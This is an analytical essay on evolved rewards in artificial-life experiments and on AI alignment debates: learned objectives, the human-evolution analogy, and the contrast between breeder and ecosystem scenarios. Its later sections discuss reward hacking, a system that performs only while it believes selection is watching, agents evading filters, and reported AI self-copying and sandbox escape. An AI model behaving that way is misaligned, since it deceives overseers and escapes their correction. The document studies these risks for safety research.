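Bailey also chose the rule for updating rewards, which the network could in principle exploit. The network learns to collect reward, and its behaviour affects the coefficients of later generations, so it might learn to raise them. Bailey looked for this in steady conditions, with RULE and evolving bodies both switched on, and found no systematic increase in the coefficients. The need to survive may have prevented it, since more time on one activity means less on another. Bailey leaves open whether a more complex world would offer more opportunities for exploits.

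During development, the network did exploit the world itself. A mistake in the formula for the energy used in movement had reversed the sign of velocity. The Ents quickly learned to gain energy without eating by travelling backwards in tight circles as fast as possible.

Even a complete record of the evolved rewards would not show what they are for. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum while all its other rewards fall. The extra eating might have spread because it starved out a second species that competed for space, even though the population's goal would appear to be food. Another behaviour might have achieved the same thing. The two populations with a coin coefficient of 0.03 illustrate a similar difficulty.

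### How far the result can be trusted

Bailey's populations revised rewards that Bailey had designed. Bailey chose the seven parts, the starting coefficients, the fixed penalty for pain and the size of each step, and wrote the update rule, which did not evolve. All the runs took place in one simulated world with one species of Ent and plants that did not evolve. Each condition of the coin, vitamin and poison experiments had between 6 and 12 runs, which is enough to separate 0 survivors from 10 but not to rank survival rates of 75%, 80% and 83%.

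The study also lacks a control in which coefficients change at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the mother's experience and how much from having rewards that vary at all. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, show how much the choice of control can matter. Their agents rest, harvest or divide on a grid, and parents pass on part of what they have learned about the value of each action. The reward stays fixed.

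Wu and colleagues allowed 512 inherited updates per population, all of the same size, and counted how many populations came to fill at least 95% of the grid for a sustained period. All 20 succeeded when the updates followed what parents had learned. When the program scattered the changes randomly across the whole table of values, only 2 of 20 did. A stricter control kept the size of the change for each situation and randomised only which actions it favoured. With that control 18 of 20 succeeded, so the remaining difference was mostly in speed. They took an average of 7,160 rounds, compared with 2,290 for populations whose updates followed what parents had learned.

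The equivalent control for RULE would raise or lower each coefficient at random at every birth, by the same step β. RULE would probably do better than this control, because the shared network cannot detect an Ent's coefficients. A random change would therefore have no direct effect on that Ent's behaviour or number of offspring, so selection would have little to act on. The size of RULE's advantage can't be known without running the test. The journal lists no code for Bailey's paper, so an outside group would probably have to rebuild the world from its description.

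### Later experiments with evolving rewards

Two later studies let rewards evolve in other ways, though neither repeats Bailey's experiment. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), every agent has its own network and learns from reward weights that it inherits genetically, so an inherited reward can change the behaviour of the agent that carries it. Agents die when their energy runs out, or by chance at a rate that depends on their age and energy. Selection therefore acts on rewards more directly than it does among Ents, without needing a written rule that compares a mother's experience with an expectation.

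Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, remove the struggle for food. Their system evolves a population of pairs, each made up of a reward written as a short program and a policy trained on that reward. One language model reviews the population and proposes changes, and another writes the new reward programs. The system then scores every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its reward than random behaviour and every other policy in the population. The designers wrote this condition, but it does not specify what the rewards should be for.

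Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card-handling world and three simulated control problems, with three runs of each. The final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the model that plans the changes. They then froze the policies evolved in the card world and trained a controller to switch between them on ten tasks that were not used during evolution. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller outperformed policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000. The designers had fixed the ten tasks before evolution began, but they did not require the evolved rewards to be useful for them.

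## Why it is hard to make such a network do a chosen task

Most people who build a network want it to do a particular job, and Bailey's surviving populations mostly survived by neglecting theirs. A designer who wants the job done has much less direct control over an evolved reward than over an assigned one:

assigned reward: behaviour = L(r, E, m), where the designer writes r

intrinsic reward: behaviour = L(r(g), E, m(g)), where selection produces g

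L is learning over one lifetime, r is the reward and E is the environment. The remaining machinery, m, includes the senses, the learning method and any inborn habits, and g is the genome. When the reward is assigned, the designer can turn a coin collector into a parcel carrier by writing a new r and training the network again.

In the second line, the designer does not write r, which leaves four indirect ways to make the network do a chosen task. The designer can add an assigned reward to the inherited one, change the environment so that doing the task yields something the network is already rewarded for, let only networks that do the task reproduce, or alter the inherited reward by hand.

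### A forager and its parcels

Suppose a hypothetical forager has evolved a reward of 0.3 for each piece of food and finds a piece every 10 seconds. The designer wants it to carry parcels to a depot and adds a bonus for each delivery, which takes 20 seconds. Foraging for 20 seconds would earn 0.6, so a forager that maximises its reward ignores the parcels unless the bonus exceeds 0.6. If food becomes twice as common, the bonus must exceed 1.2.

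The bonus can also be too large. If the reward for food never varied, the forager would switch entirely to parcels as soon as the bonus passed 0.6, and would starve. Hunger could instead raise the reward for food, from 0.3 when the forager is well fed to 1.5 when it is close to death. The forager would then deliver parcels between meals, as long as the bonus was less than a starving forager would earn from 20 seconds of foraging.

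| Time to find one piece of food | Bonus needed for any deliveries | Bonus at which the forager starves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 seconds | 1.2 | 6.0 |

No single bonus works in all three worlds. With a bonus of 1.0, the forager delivers parcels and stays fed in the middle row's world, delivers nothing where food is plentiful, and delivers parcels until it dies where food is scarce. The designer here knows what food is worth to the forager. With a real evolved reward, the designer would have to measure those values, and the next generation might inherit different ones.

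Putting food at the depot avoids part of this problem and also keeps the forager alive. Suppose the forager gets n pieces of food for each delivery, a piece is currently worth f to it, and food elsewhere turns up every T seconds. A delivery is then worth n × f, and 20 seconds of foraging are worth (20/T) × f. The f cancels, so the forager prefers deliveries whenever n is greater than 20/T, which is more than two pieces in the original world and more than four where food is twice as common. The designer doesn't need to know how rewarding food is or how hungry the forager is, although the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a third piece may be worth less than the first.

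Bailey's vitamins show that this can work, since the reward for coins rose to its maximum once they supplied energy. But the forager is still pursuing food. If the depot releases food whenever something heavy lands on its floor, the forager can get food by dropping a stone there instead of a parcel.

With either kind of reward, the forager has to complete a delivery before it can learn that deliveries are rewarded. Bailey raises the same difficulty with rewarding a simulated animal only for surviving offspring. Such an animal must carry out several unrewarded behaviours, perhaps many times, before its first reward, and it is unlikely to do so by chance.

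### Breeding a new reward or editing the old one

The designer could leave the bonus unchanged and let only the foragers with the most deliveries reproduce. The designer would not need to know what the foragers value. This method is slow because each life produces only one score. It also does not let the designer choose what changes. Deliveries could increase because foragers inherit a reward for parcels, a reward for something near the depot, or a habit of carrying things. They could also increase because foragers inherit a weaker reward for food, which makes the bonus more attractive and starvation more likely.

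The designer also has to keep the score in place. A delivery takes 20 seconds that a forager could have spent eating, so without the score, foragers that like parcels would tend to have fewer offspring. If the designer later wants parcels brought back from the depot, the population has to evolve again.

Editing the inherited reward looks more direct. In Bailey's world it would take one line of code, because the reward is a sum of seven named terms. Ackley and Littman's agents inherit a small evaluation network instead, so the designer would first have to find out what its weights do. Correcting an apparent mistake could also make the agents behave worse, because other inherited parts may depend on it. Batali and Grundy's agents misjudged some states, but their other inherited parts had evolved to work with those errors.

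Even a successful edit may not last, because evolution can keep changing the reward, as it did with the reward for coins in Bailey's populations. The designer can prevent this by keeping the reward from changing between generations, but it is then effectively an assigned reward, and evolution can no longer correct it when it becomes harmful.

### What a genome can point at

It is also hard to write "deliver parcels" into a genome because an inherited reward has to respond to some signal, and a newborn network has no signal for "parcel delivered" unless the designer provides one. The network may later learn the concept, but nobody can predict which of its units will represent it.

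Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the same obstacle applies to human genes. A person's idea of death forms during life, probably at no predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't wire up a circuit that makes the person afraid whenever they think about death. It can connect a circuit to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, because those are in a predictable place, and such a circuit could produce reward at the sight of a cute face. Turner infers that genes specify fairly simple machinery, such as how the brain learns and which basic signals are rewarding, and that most human values develop from it.

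Turner argues that learned concepts don't end up in roughly the same place in everyone, since people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked a fixed location for the concept of a person, blind people would lose whatever that circuit contributed. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

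Commenters on the essay think evolution had better methods than this. One points out that organisms sought food and avoided danger long before they had large learning brains, so the genome could tie goals to existing bodily signals, such as hunger, and the brain could learn what affects those signals. Another suggests that the genome supplies a crude detector that is accurate enough, at one early stage, to pick out the right learned concept. In imprinting, for example, a duckling follows the first large moving thing it meets, which is usually its mother but occasionally a person.

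Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has a fuller account of how innate drives could become attached to learned ideas. He proposes that most of the brain learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain drives that the genome specifies. These older parts have crude senses of their own and respond when, for example, something sweet reaches the tongue. The learning parts learn to predict that response, so the thought of a bakery becomes attractive even though no gene refers to bakeries. A comment on *The heritability of human values* adds that innate rewards change as the body develops, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

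That essay criticises Turner's view on behaviour-genetic grounds. But heritable differences in values would not refute Turner, because genes could shift a person's values by changing how rewarding certain basic signals are, without specifying any concept.

If Turner is even roughly right, a designer can build in a reward only for things that reach the network through a fixed input, or for a stand-in that usually accompanies the task. For the forager, the stand-in might be a sudden drop in the load on its gripper while it is at the depot. The network would learn which events occur with that signal, and might come to value putting down anything heavy.

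### Keeping the task score outside the agent

As a compromise, engineers can choose the task and let a program search for the inner reward. The program proposes a reward, lets agents learn from it, and measures how well they do the task. It then keeps and varies the rewards whose agents scored best. The agents never receive the task score. For the forager, that score could be the number of parcels delivered. An agent that had never delivered a parcel could learn nothing from this number, so the inner reward could instead include food, carrying and progress towards the depot.

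Singh and colleagues' experiments used this arrangement, and the best reward they found did far better than a direct copy of the score. In more recent systems, language models write the candidate rewards as code. Bolouri and colleagues describe one such system, Eureka, as repeatedly generating reward code with feedback from the policies trained on it. The self-rewriting hyperagents described earlier also improved at writing rewards for a simulated robot.

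The search takes a lot of computation because the program has to test each reward over whole lifetimes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards in their box world and averaged each over 200 lives of 10,000 steps. That is 108 billion steps, not counting the different learning settings they tried for each reward.

The reward it finds may also suit only the conditions of the search. In the version of the box world where food was available from the start, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open and between −0.01 and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box raised the reward by at least 0.11. When food was missing for the first half of a longer life, opening a box raised the best reward by only 0.04. The boxes, the agent's design and the scoring were the same in both versions, so a designer who expects the wrong food schedule will search for the wrong reward.

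Bolouri and colleagues instead evolved rewards first and introduced tasks afterwards. The table compares controllers that switch between 15 evolved policies with policies trained from scratch on the same card tasks for 20,000 episodes each.

| Source of the 15 policies | Practice on the task | Win rate against training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5,000 episodes | 46.7% |
| Full system | 10,000 episodes | 61.7% |
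| Without the model that plans changes | 10,000 episodes | 53.3% |
| Rewards written without reference to earlier ones | 10,000 episodes | 46.7% |

Evolved rewards can therefore produce skills that are useful for tasks the search never used. But the episode counts leave out the work of evolving the policies, and that work is worthwhile only if the designer has many tasks. Bolouri and colleagues say that training for the task is still appropriate when the designer knows the single objective in advance.

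Another option is to keep revising the reward while the network learns. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models learning creative writing and roleplay, which have no answer key. An AI designer examines the model's recent outputs and their rewards, then rewrites the reward system. This produced the best results according to all three judges and reduced reward hacking. Even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable when Li and colleagues kept it fixed, partly because a model can learn to exploit the reward, and partly because its answers can become so alike in score that the reward no longer separates good ones from bad. The method does not breed a population, but it too requires someone or something to decide whether a new reward is better than the old one, and the AI designer makes much of that decision.

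Keeping the score separate from the reward the agent learns from gives the designer a reliable way to choose between rewards. But it loses some of what made evolved rewards interesting, because the search discards any reward that does not serve the score, even if the resulting behaviour might be useful elsewhere. The score can also have loopholes, like any fitness function. And because even a high-scoring agent has learned from a different reward, it may be pursuing something other than the task.

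### The same behaviour from different aims

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their three levels of incentive partly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper considers a search that produces a system with its own objective. The search ranks systems by what they do, so a system with an unintended objective ranks as high as one with the intended objective if both behave the same way during the search.

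Suppose every depot in the forager's world stands beside a pond. One forager inherits a reward for completed deliveries and makes 40 in its life. Another inherits a reward for being near water while carrying something. The blue of the pond is visible from far away, so the second forager learns the route sooner and makes 42 deliveries, and selection for deliveries favours it. If the designer then builds a depot on dry ground, the first forager still delivers, but the second carries its parcel to the nearest pond.

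Varying the environment would help. If a fraction p of lives have dry depots, and the second forager delivers nothing in those lives, its average is 42 × (1 − p). This falls below 40 once p exceeds about 4.8%, and selection then favours the forager that values deliveries. So a little variation is enough in this case, but the designer has to realise that water might matter. Other coincidences could remain, such as the depot's colour or the sound of its door.

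Bolouri and colleagues provide evidence that an agent's success at an objective does not reveal which objective it was trained on. In one run of the card world, a policy trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver did better on several other rewards than the policies trained on them. It displaced those policies, and the population became less varied for a time. Anyone who saw only its scores could have attributed several different aims to it. The rules of the card world never changed, so the test does not show what the policy would pursue in a new world.

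Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's reward from examples of its behaviour, has the same limit. Bailey notes that several reward functions can fit the same examples, that the methods can wrongly explain actions driven by features they don't include, and that they cannot supply rewards for situations nobody has observed. In the pond world, a reward for deliveries and a reward for carrying things to water would both fit the examples well.

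Hubinger and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a system understands that it is undergoing selection. It might then do the task because good results protect its own objective from change, and stop once selection ends. Adding dry depots would not reliably expose such a system, since it could deliver to those too while it believed that the results affected selection.

### Human evolution as evidence

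Human evolution is the best-known example of a gap between what selection favours and what the resulting creatures want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet and fatty food. This taste used to lead them to eat well. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares sums up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for" and says that this small difference became a big one when people invented fast food and Oreos.

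Part of the argument, as Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is that it would have been very hard to foresee from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to reveal similarly little about what an AI will want elsewhere. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Its guess is that current AIs are acquiring strange impulses a little like a squirrel's, but it says that the argument does not depend on that picture and that any way of growing a superintelligence would run into complications of some kind.

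Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, denies that human evolution is any evidence about AI. People keep learning all their lives, so in Pope's terms ancestral and modern humans are different training runs of the same system on different data. The usual comparison instead treats people as a system trained on the savannah and then moved to a world with ice cream. Modern people who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it, so on this view the example does not show a trained system behaving differently when it meets new inputs.

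Pope also attributes the gap to the two levels of human development. Evolution adjusts the genome once per generation. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, guided by inner signals that don't refer to genetic fitness. To repeat this with AI, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goals leave out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised, which Pope says no sane developer would do.

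That is a good reason to doubt the analogy for networks trained directly on a task, but a much weaker one for networks with evolved rewards, because their designers build the two levels on purpose. In Ackley and Littman's world and in Singh and colleagues' experiments, an outer search shapes a reward and an inner learner then pursues it for a lifetime. The imbalance is far smaller than in humans, since Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents lived for only 10,000 steps, but the best reward still differed greatly from what the search had selected for. Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't help the designer here either, because the designer selects the inherited reward, and a new learner that starts with it in a changed world may behave in ways the designer did not want.

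Pope had written that once we understand the mechanism behind a human transition and it does not apply to AI, there is no reason to cite evolution in forecasts at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope's evolution provides no evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since something about the mechanism nearly always differs. Pope says in a comment on that reply that the claim was narrower and concerned two patterns of argument: treating the sudden rise in human abilities as evidence that AI will have one too, and then trying to keep evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

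Other critics prefer a different comparison with biology. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders can change behaviour, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite foxes that became tame within 30 generations. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that natural selection favoured different traits at different times, whereas people who train an image classifier always select for classifying pictures the way they want. An AI should therefore be much more likely to do what it was selected for.

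Breeding networks by a constant criterion removes one source of trouble. Under survival selection, what helps a network survive changes whenever its rivals change. In Tierra, for example, resistance to one kind of parasite stopped being enough once another evolved. But even under breeding, the criterion applies only to behaviour. The designer in the pond example selected for deliveries in every generation and still got the forager that values water, because valuing water always led to deliveries in that world.

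Human evolution shows that selection can produce capable agents whose aims differ from what selection favoured, and the experiments with evolved rewards had the same result. But human evolution is a single case, so it cannot show how often such differences arise or how large they usually are.

### When a different aim is better than the one selected for

Ecoffet and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Reason spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to work out where their desires came from and whether they were worth having. People also built cultures and institutions that serve other purposes.

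AI safety research usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of ability can go together with any goal, so a very capable agent could devote itself to something worthless. The standard example is a machine that turns everything into paperclips, even though it can understand that this is trivial. Researchers who expect agents to be tied this firmly to one objective therefore try to get it exactly right. But in an open-ended search that selects for survival in the hope of producing intelligence, an agent that cared only about survival would be a failure.

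Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the two approaches may be fundamentally in tension, and do not claim to resolve that tension. They connect the question to the philosophical debate over whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, a search is more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgments as people. If they don't, there would be no such truths to lead an evolved agent towards human values.

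How much this helps a designer depends on how broad the designer's purpose is. Someone who hopes for beneficial intelligence but cannot define it might welcome an agent that develops values beyond its inherited rewards. Someone who only wants parcels delivered can already measure success by counting deliveries. If the forager came to value exploring for its own sake, it might find a shorter route to the depot, or it might stop carrying parcels.

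## Ways to steer an evolving system and what each costs

A designer who cannot write the goal into a network can still intervene in the search that produces the network. The methods differ in what the designer has to know beforehand and in their drawbacks. They may take people's time, use more computation, or keep the search from finding behaviour it would otherwise have found.

### A person in the maze

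Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, reused the two mazes on which novelty search had beaten selection by distance to the goal, but had a person choose the parents. The screen showed 12 robots at a time, each as a trail through the maze. The user marked the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred the next 12 directly from the marked robots. "Novelty" ran a novelty search in the background, starting from the marked robots, until it had 12 behaviours unlike those already seen. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search for the goal.

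Six people who already knew evolutionary algorithms each solved every maze five times, giving 30 runs per maze, the same number as the other methods. Users could restart when they got stuck, but the totals include the abandoned attempts.

| Who or what selected | Evaluations, medium maze | Evaluations, hard maze | Human choices, medium | Human choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the novelty button | 6,729 | 7,481 | 30 | 32 |
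| Person without it | 12,741 | 24,447 | 149 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 | – | – |
| Score for following the right route | 22,594 | 26,954 | – | – |
| Score for distance to the goal | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs | – | – |

An obvious explanation is that the users could see the way out. Woolley and Stanley tested this with a score that also contained the route. They placed waypoints along it, invisible to the robot, and set

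fitness = n + (1 − d)

where n is the number of waypoints the robot has passed and d is the remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered a quarter of the way to the fourth scores 3.25. On the hard maze, this score still needed more than three times as many evaluations as a person with the novelty button. People without the button saw the whole maze too, and did only slightly better than the waypoints. Most of the gain therefore came from the combination, in which the computer collected unusual behaviours and the person threw out the hopeless ones. Woolley and Stanley think people also notice warning signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as a trail that doubles back on itself before rejoining the route.

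In interactive evolution, the user has to recognise a promising behaviour, which is much easier than defining one. But users tire, so sessions usually last only 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder got round this by letting visitors continue each other's work. They needed 74 generations to reach the skull image, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, explored paying people to make the selections.

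This kind of control is also coarse. Someone who makes 32 choices from screens of 12 sees about 384 behaviours, or one in twenty of those the computer ran on the hard maze. Nobody sees the rest, which is harmless when a simulated robot gets stuck in a corner but not when a behaviour is dangerous to try. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying whether such hybrids can make what a search produces safer, but the maze experiment measured only speed and network size.

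People who choose which robots to breed also limit exploration. Far fewer of their robots stopped in dead ends than robots evolved with novelty search. Avoiding dead ends saves time in a maze, but a user who rejected every robot that landed on its back would never have found the one that walks on its elbows.

### Letting a model choose

A model of people's preferences can keep rating behaviours after a person would get tired. Engineers usually build one by showing people pairs of behaviours, recording which they prefer, and training a network to predict their choices. Ecoffet and colleagues propose using such models to guide open-ended evolution.

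The designer has to supply examples, which can only come from behaviour that already exists. Woolley and Stanley expect a person's criteria to change during a search, as Stanley's did when the alien face he was evolving turned into a car. A model trained on his early choices would have kept selecting for faces.

Selection also concentrates a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly gives a high score to one poor candidate in 1,000. A user with the same error rate who judged 384 poor candidates would probably approve none of them. If a search used the model to score 250,000 poor candidates, about 250 would score well, and the search would breed from them. Retraining the model on fresh judgements helps, but uses up the user's attention, which the model was supposed to save.

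*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about using language models to judge what is interesting, as OMNI does. A search guided by such a model may produce things that are new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. People may not notice these flaws if the results become too complex for them to evaluate.

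### Behaviour that must never run

A minimal criterion stops a robot that hits a wall from having offspring, but only after the collision. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call selective discovery. In the simple version, novelty search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever running a network that crashes. In the harder version, the designer gives a MAP-Elites search two lists of niches. The search must find excellent solutions for the niches on the first list without ever finding a good solution for any on the second.

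A requirement that no candidate ever crash is hard to meet. If one candidate in ten would crash and a filter catches 99.9% of these before they run, about 25 crashes still get through over 250,000 evaluations, the limit in the maze experiments.

The filter has to predict behaviour from a genome, which is difficult, as described in earlier sections. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a search could stay within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. That distance has to be measured in behaviour rather than in genomes, because a small genetic change can have an enormous effect, as it did in the toy robot. In practice, the designer needs a good enough simulator or other model in which to test the candidate first.

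How much a ban limits discovery depends on what it rules out. A rule against running any robot that falls would have left Lehman and Stanley's search for two-legged walkers with almost nothing to start from. Limiting the size of each step can restrict discovery much less, as POET's gradually harder courses showed.

Sheth and colleagues propose a related limit on how much more complex each product may be than the last, so that the people checking them can keep up. This slows the search, but it can still reach anything that a series of small steps can reach. Anything that requires a jump would be ruled out.

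### Measuring how far a search can be steered

All of this assumes that the designer's settings affect the outcome predictably. Ecoffet and colleagues' fork test would check that by splitting a search into copies with different random seeds. Features that turn out the same in every copy were already settled at the fork, by the set-up or by the copies' shared history.

Forking a run at several points would also show when an outcome becomes likely, as the *E. coli* replays did for growth on citrate. Forking a ten-day POET run into nine copies on day five, following Taylor and Hallam's rule of thumb, would increase the computation from 10 to 50 machine-days.

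Another of the 2020 proposals is to learn which incentives lead to a given result. The experimenter writes down an ideal objective, which is assumed to capture everything they want. A controller then sets the incentives of an open-ended search, compares the resulting agents against the objective, and adjusts the incentives for the next run. This tests whether anyone could steer such a search even if they knew exactly what they wanted. The controller needs a full search for each adjustment, so one that needed 100 ten-day runs would take 1,000 machine-days, which makes small worlds the only realistic place to start.

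Partial versions of these tests exist. The bacterial replays are fork tests on living organisms, and the Aevol researchers ran similar tests on digital ones. Singh and colleagues tried a version of learned incentives when they searched for the best reward for one learner in a fixed range of worlds. Ecoffet and colleagues mention 2018 work by Houthooft and others as a first step in that direction. None of these experiments involves a search that invents its own tasks, which is where the proposals would matter most. Six years on, Sheth and colleagues say researchers still need to develop safety benchmarks for open-ended systems.

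Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a low-effort check on how agents behave outside the world they evolved in. A researcher could evolve walkers in POET, change some of the simulator's physical constants or rebuild it with more accurate physics, and see which walkers still work. This should expose behaviour that depends on faulty physics, such as the soft robots' vibration, unless the altered simulator has the same fault.

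### Foxes and toads

Breeding can also begin after the search has ended. Ecoffet and colleagues take dogs and tame foxes as evidence that evolution's products respond well to it. Breeders made friendly animals out of wolves and foxes, which nobody had designed, and with foxes it took only 30 generations. The breeders had to recognise a tame fox and decide which animals had young, but they did not have to understand a fox's brain.

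In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that the fox experiment's conclusions had been overstated. They traced its founding foxes to eastern Canada, where farmers had already been breeding foxes for fur. Their criticism is mainly of the claim that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears and patched coats, and it doesn't undermine the finding that the foxes' behaviour changed. But because the founders came from farmed stock, the experiment's 30 generations don't show how long it takes to tame a wild animal.

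A designer of networks can easily run 30 generations, and can keep a copy of what the original search produced so that nothing is lost. Measuring tameness is harder. A designer who relies on a separate test may end up breeding networks that behave well only during the test, as happened to Ofria with self-copying programs.

Other interventions in nature went badly. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads failed to control it and caused ecological havoc. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that researchers should be humble about predicting effects in complex ecologies. The toads also bred without human control, whereas breeders chose which foxes had young in every generation. A Human Progress essay on AI and domestication defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction humans control, and by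 that standard counts house cats as only partly domesticated.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 PNAS article by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes the same distinction central to an argument about AI risk. It is about systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra is an example.

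They think breeders may lose control as well. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily the animals can be controlled, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a system does not need superior intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, likewise says that animal-level intelligence could be enough, especially if many robots cooperate.

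The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a drive to dominate has to be programmed by somebody or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come with ability alone.

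Chess is a convenient example for Boudry because a chess program can only output moves. We can infer little from it about an agent that can edit files and run commands. But Boudry's general point still holds, because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry show only that capacity would make escape easier. Something would still have to make a system behave in ways that lead to escape.

They answer that control itself can create the pressure. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a designer tries to eliminate 10,000 agents with a filter that ten of them can evade. The filter removes 99% of the others, leaving about 100, so the share of evaders rises from 0.1% to 9%. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 and the designer runs the filter again, evaders make up 91%. This happened with Ofria's programs,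 which had no intelligence.

If most of the agents are ones the designer wants to keep, however, those agents pass the filter too, so evaders spread only if they leave more offspring than obedient agents do. Boudry argues that evaders currently leave fewer, because laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive. That argument applies only to deception the laboratories detect.

The two sides also classify current systems differently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about this, and people also wrote the rule for picking parents.

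The case is less clear once many people can copy and modify a model. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for evading filters. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, like the farmers who produced medieval crop varieties, and argues that such varied aims make one selfish type less likely to emerge everywhere. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) had already argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. That may settle what to call the process, but the original designer has still lost control of the model, whether nature or a criminal is now selecting its descendants.

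Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend the claim that breeding itself can fail. As systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by their behaviour, which often doesn't reveal the risk of rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests. They also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without an explicit prompt, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

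Boudry replied again in *What Does AI Want?*, agreeing that breeders will see only behaviour, as dog breeders did for millennia, and that this carries some risk. Boudry objects more strongly to the other side's appeal to the precautionary principle, which tells regulators not to wait for full scientific certainty when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. A ban has downsides too, and Boudry argues that opposition to nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. A reader commenting on the essay brings up an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That would be a failure of containment, but an escape leads to evolution only if the escaped copies reproduce with heritable differences.

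Sources also disagree about how dangerous a feral population would be. The HUN-REN summary warns that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry concedes one exception, the large mammals that human hunters drove to extinction, but expects feral AIs to face well-behaved AIs as well as people. It is also uncertain how many generations such a population would need to gain new abilities. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that an evolving system built on a language model might predict which abilities it needs and copy in code that provides them, instead of waiting for the right mutation.

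Both sides nevertheless support measures against releasing self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would check a system for five properties:

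- it can copy itself or start new instances
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one version to the next
- it has ways to vary these, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, a market or survival
- it can act on its surroundings, through a browser, cloud computers or a robot, for example

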